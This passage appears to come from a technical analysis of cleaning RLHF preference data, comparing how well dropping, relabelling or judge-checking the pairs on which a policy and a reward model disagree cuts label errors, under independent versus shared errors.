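When errors are independent, dropping the disputed pairs cleans the data almost as well as asking the judge about them, and it needs no further labelling. But the policy already ranks every remaining pair the way the reward model does. The dropped pairs include all those on which the reward model was right and the policy wrong, 22.5% of the total, and these are the pairs that could have corrected the policy. Selecting by alignment potential drops fewer of them, because it keeps pairs on which the policy only slightly prefers the wrong response.

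If most errors are shared, disagreement is a poor guide however the developer uses it. Asking the judge about disputed pairs rather than random ones then lowers the share of wrong labels by only about one percentage point, compared with 7.5 points when errors are independent. SHF-CAS clearly beat random selection in experiments, but the conditions were favourable because the two models were deliberately given different training data.

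Training on disputed pairs is a bad idea if the labels come from the reward model, but a good one if the labels are right 95% of the time. If the errors in these more accurate labels are independent of the policy's, the labels contradict the policy on 32% of pairs, and the policy is wrong in 89% of those cases. In the other 11% the label is wrong, which is about twice the usual share, so the approach quickly becomes risky as label quality falls.

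To improve the labels, the judge also has to be right on more of the disputed pairs than the reward model, which is right on 56% of them when errors are independent. To leave a smaller share of errors than dropping the pairs would, the judge has to be right on more than 87.5%. If most errors are shared, the two thresholds are 67% and about 76%. A judge as accurate on disputed pairs as DeepSeek-R1 was on the hard part of RM-Bench would pass both thresholds if most errors are shared, but only the first if errors are independent.
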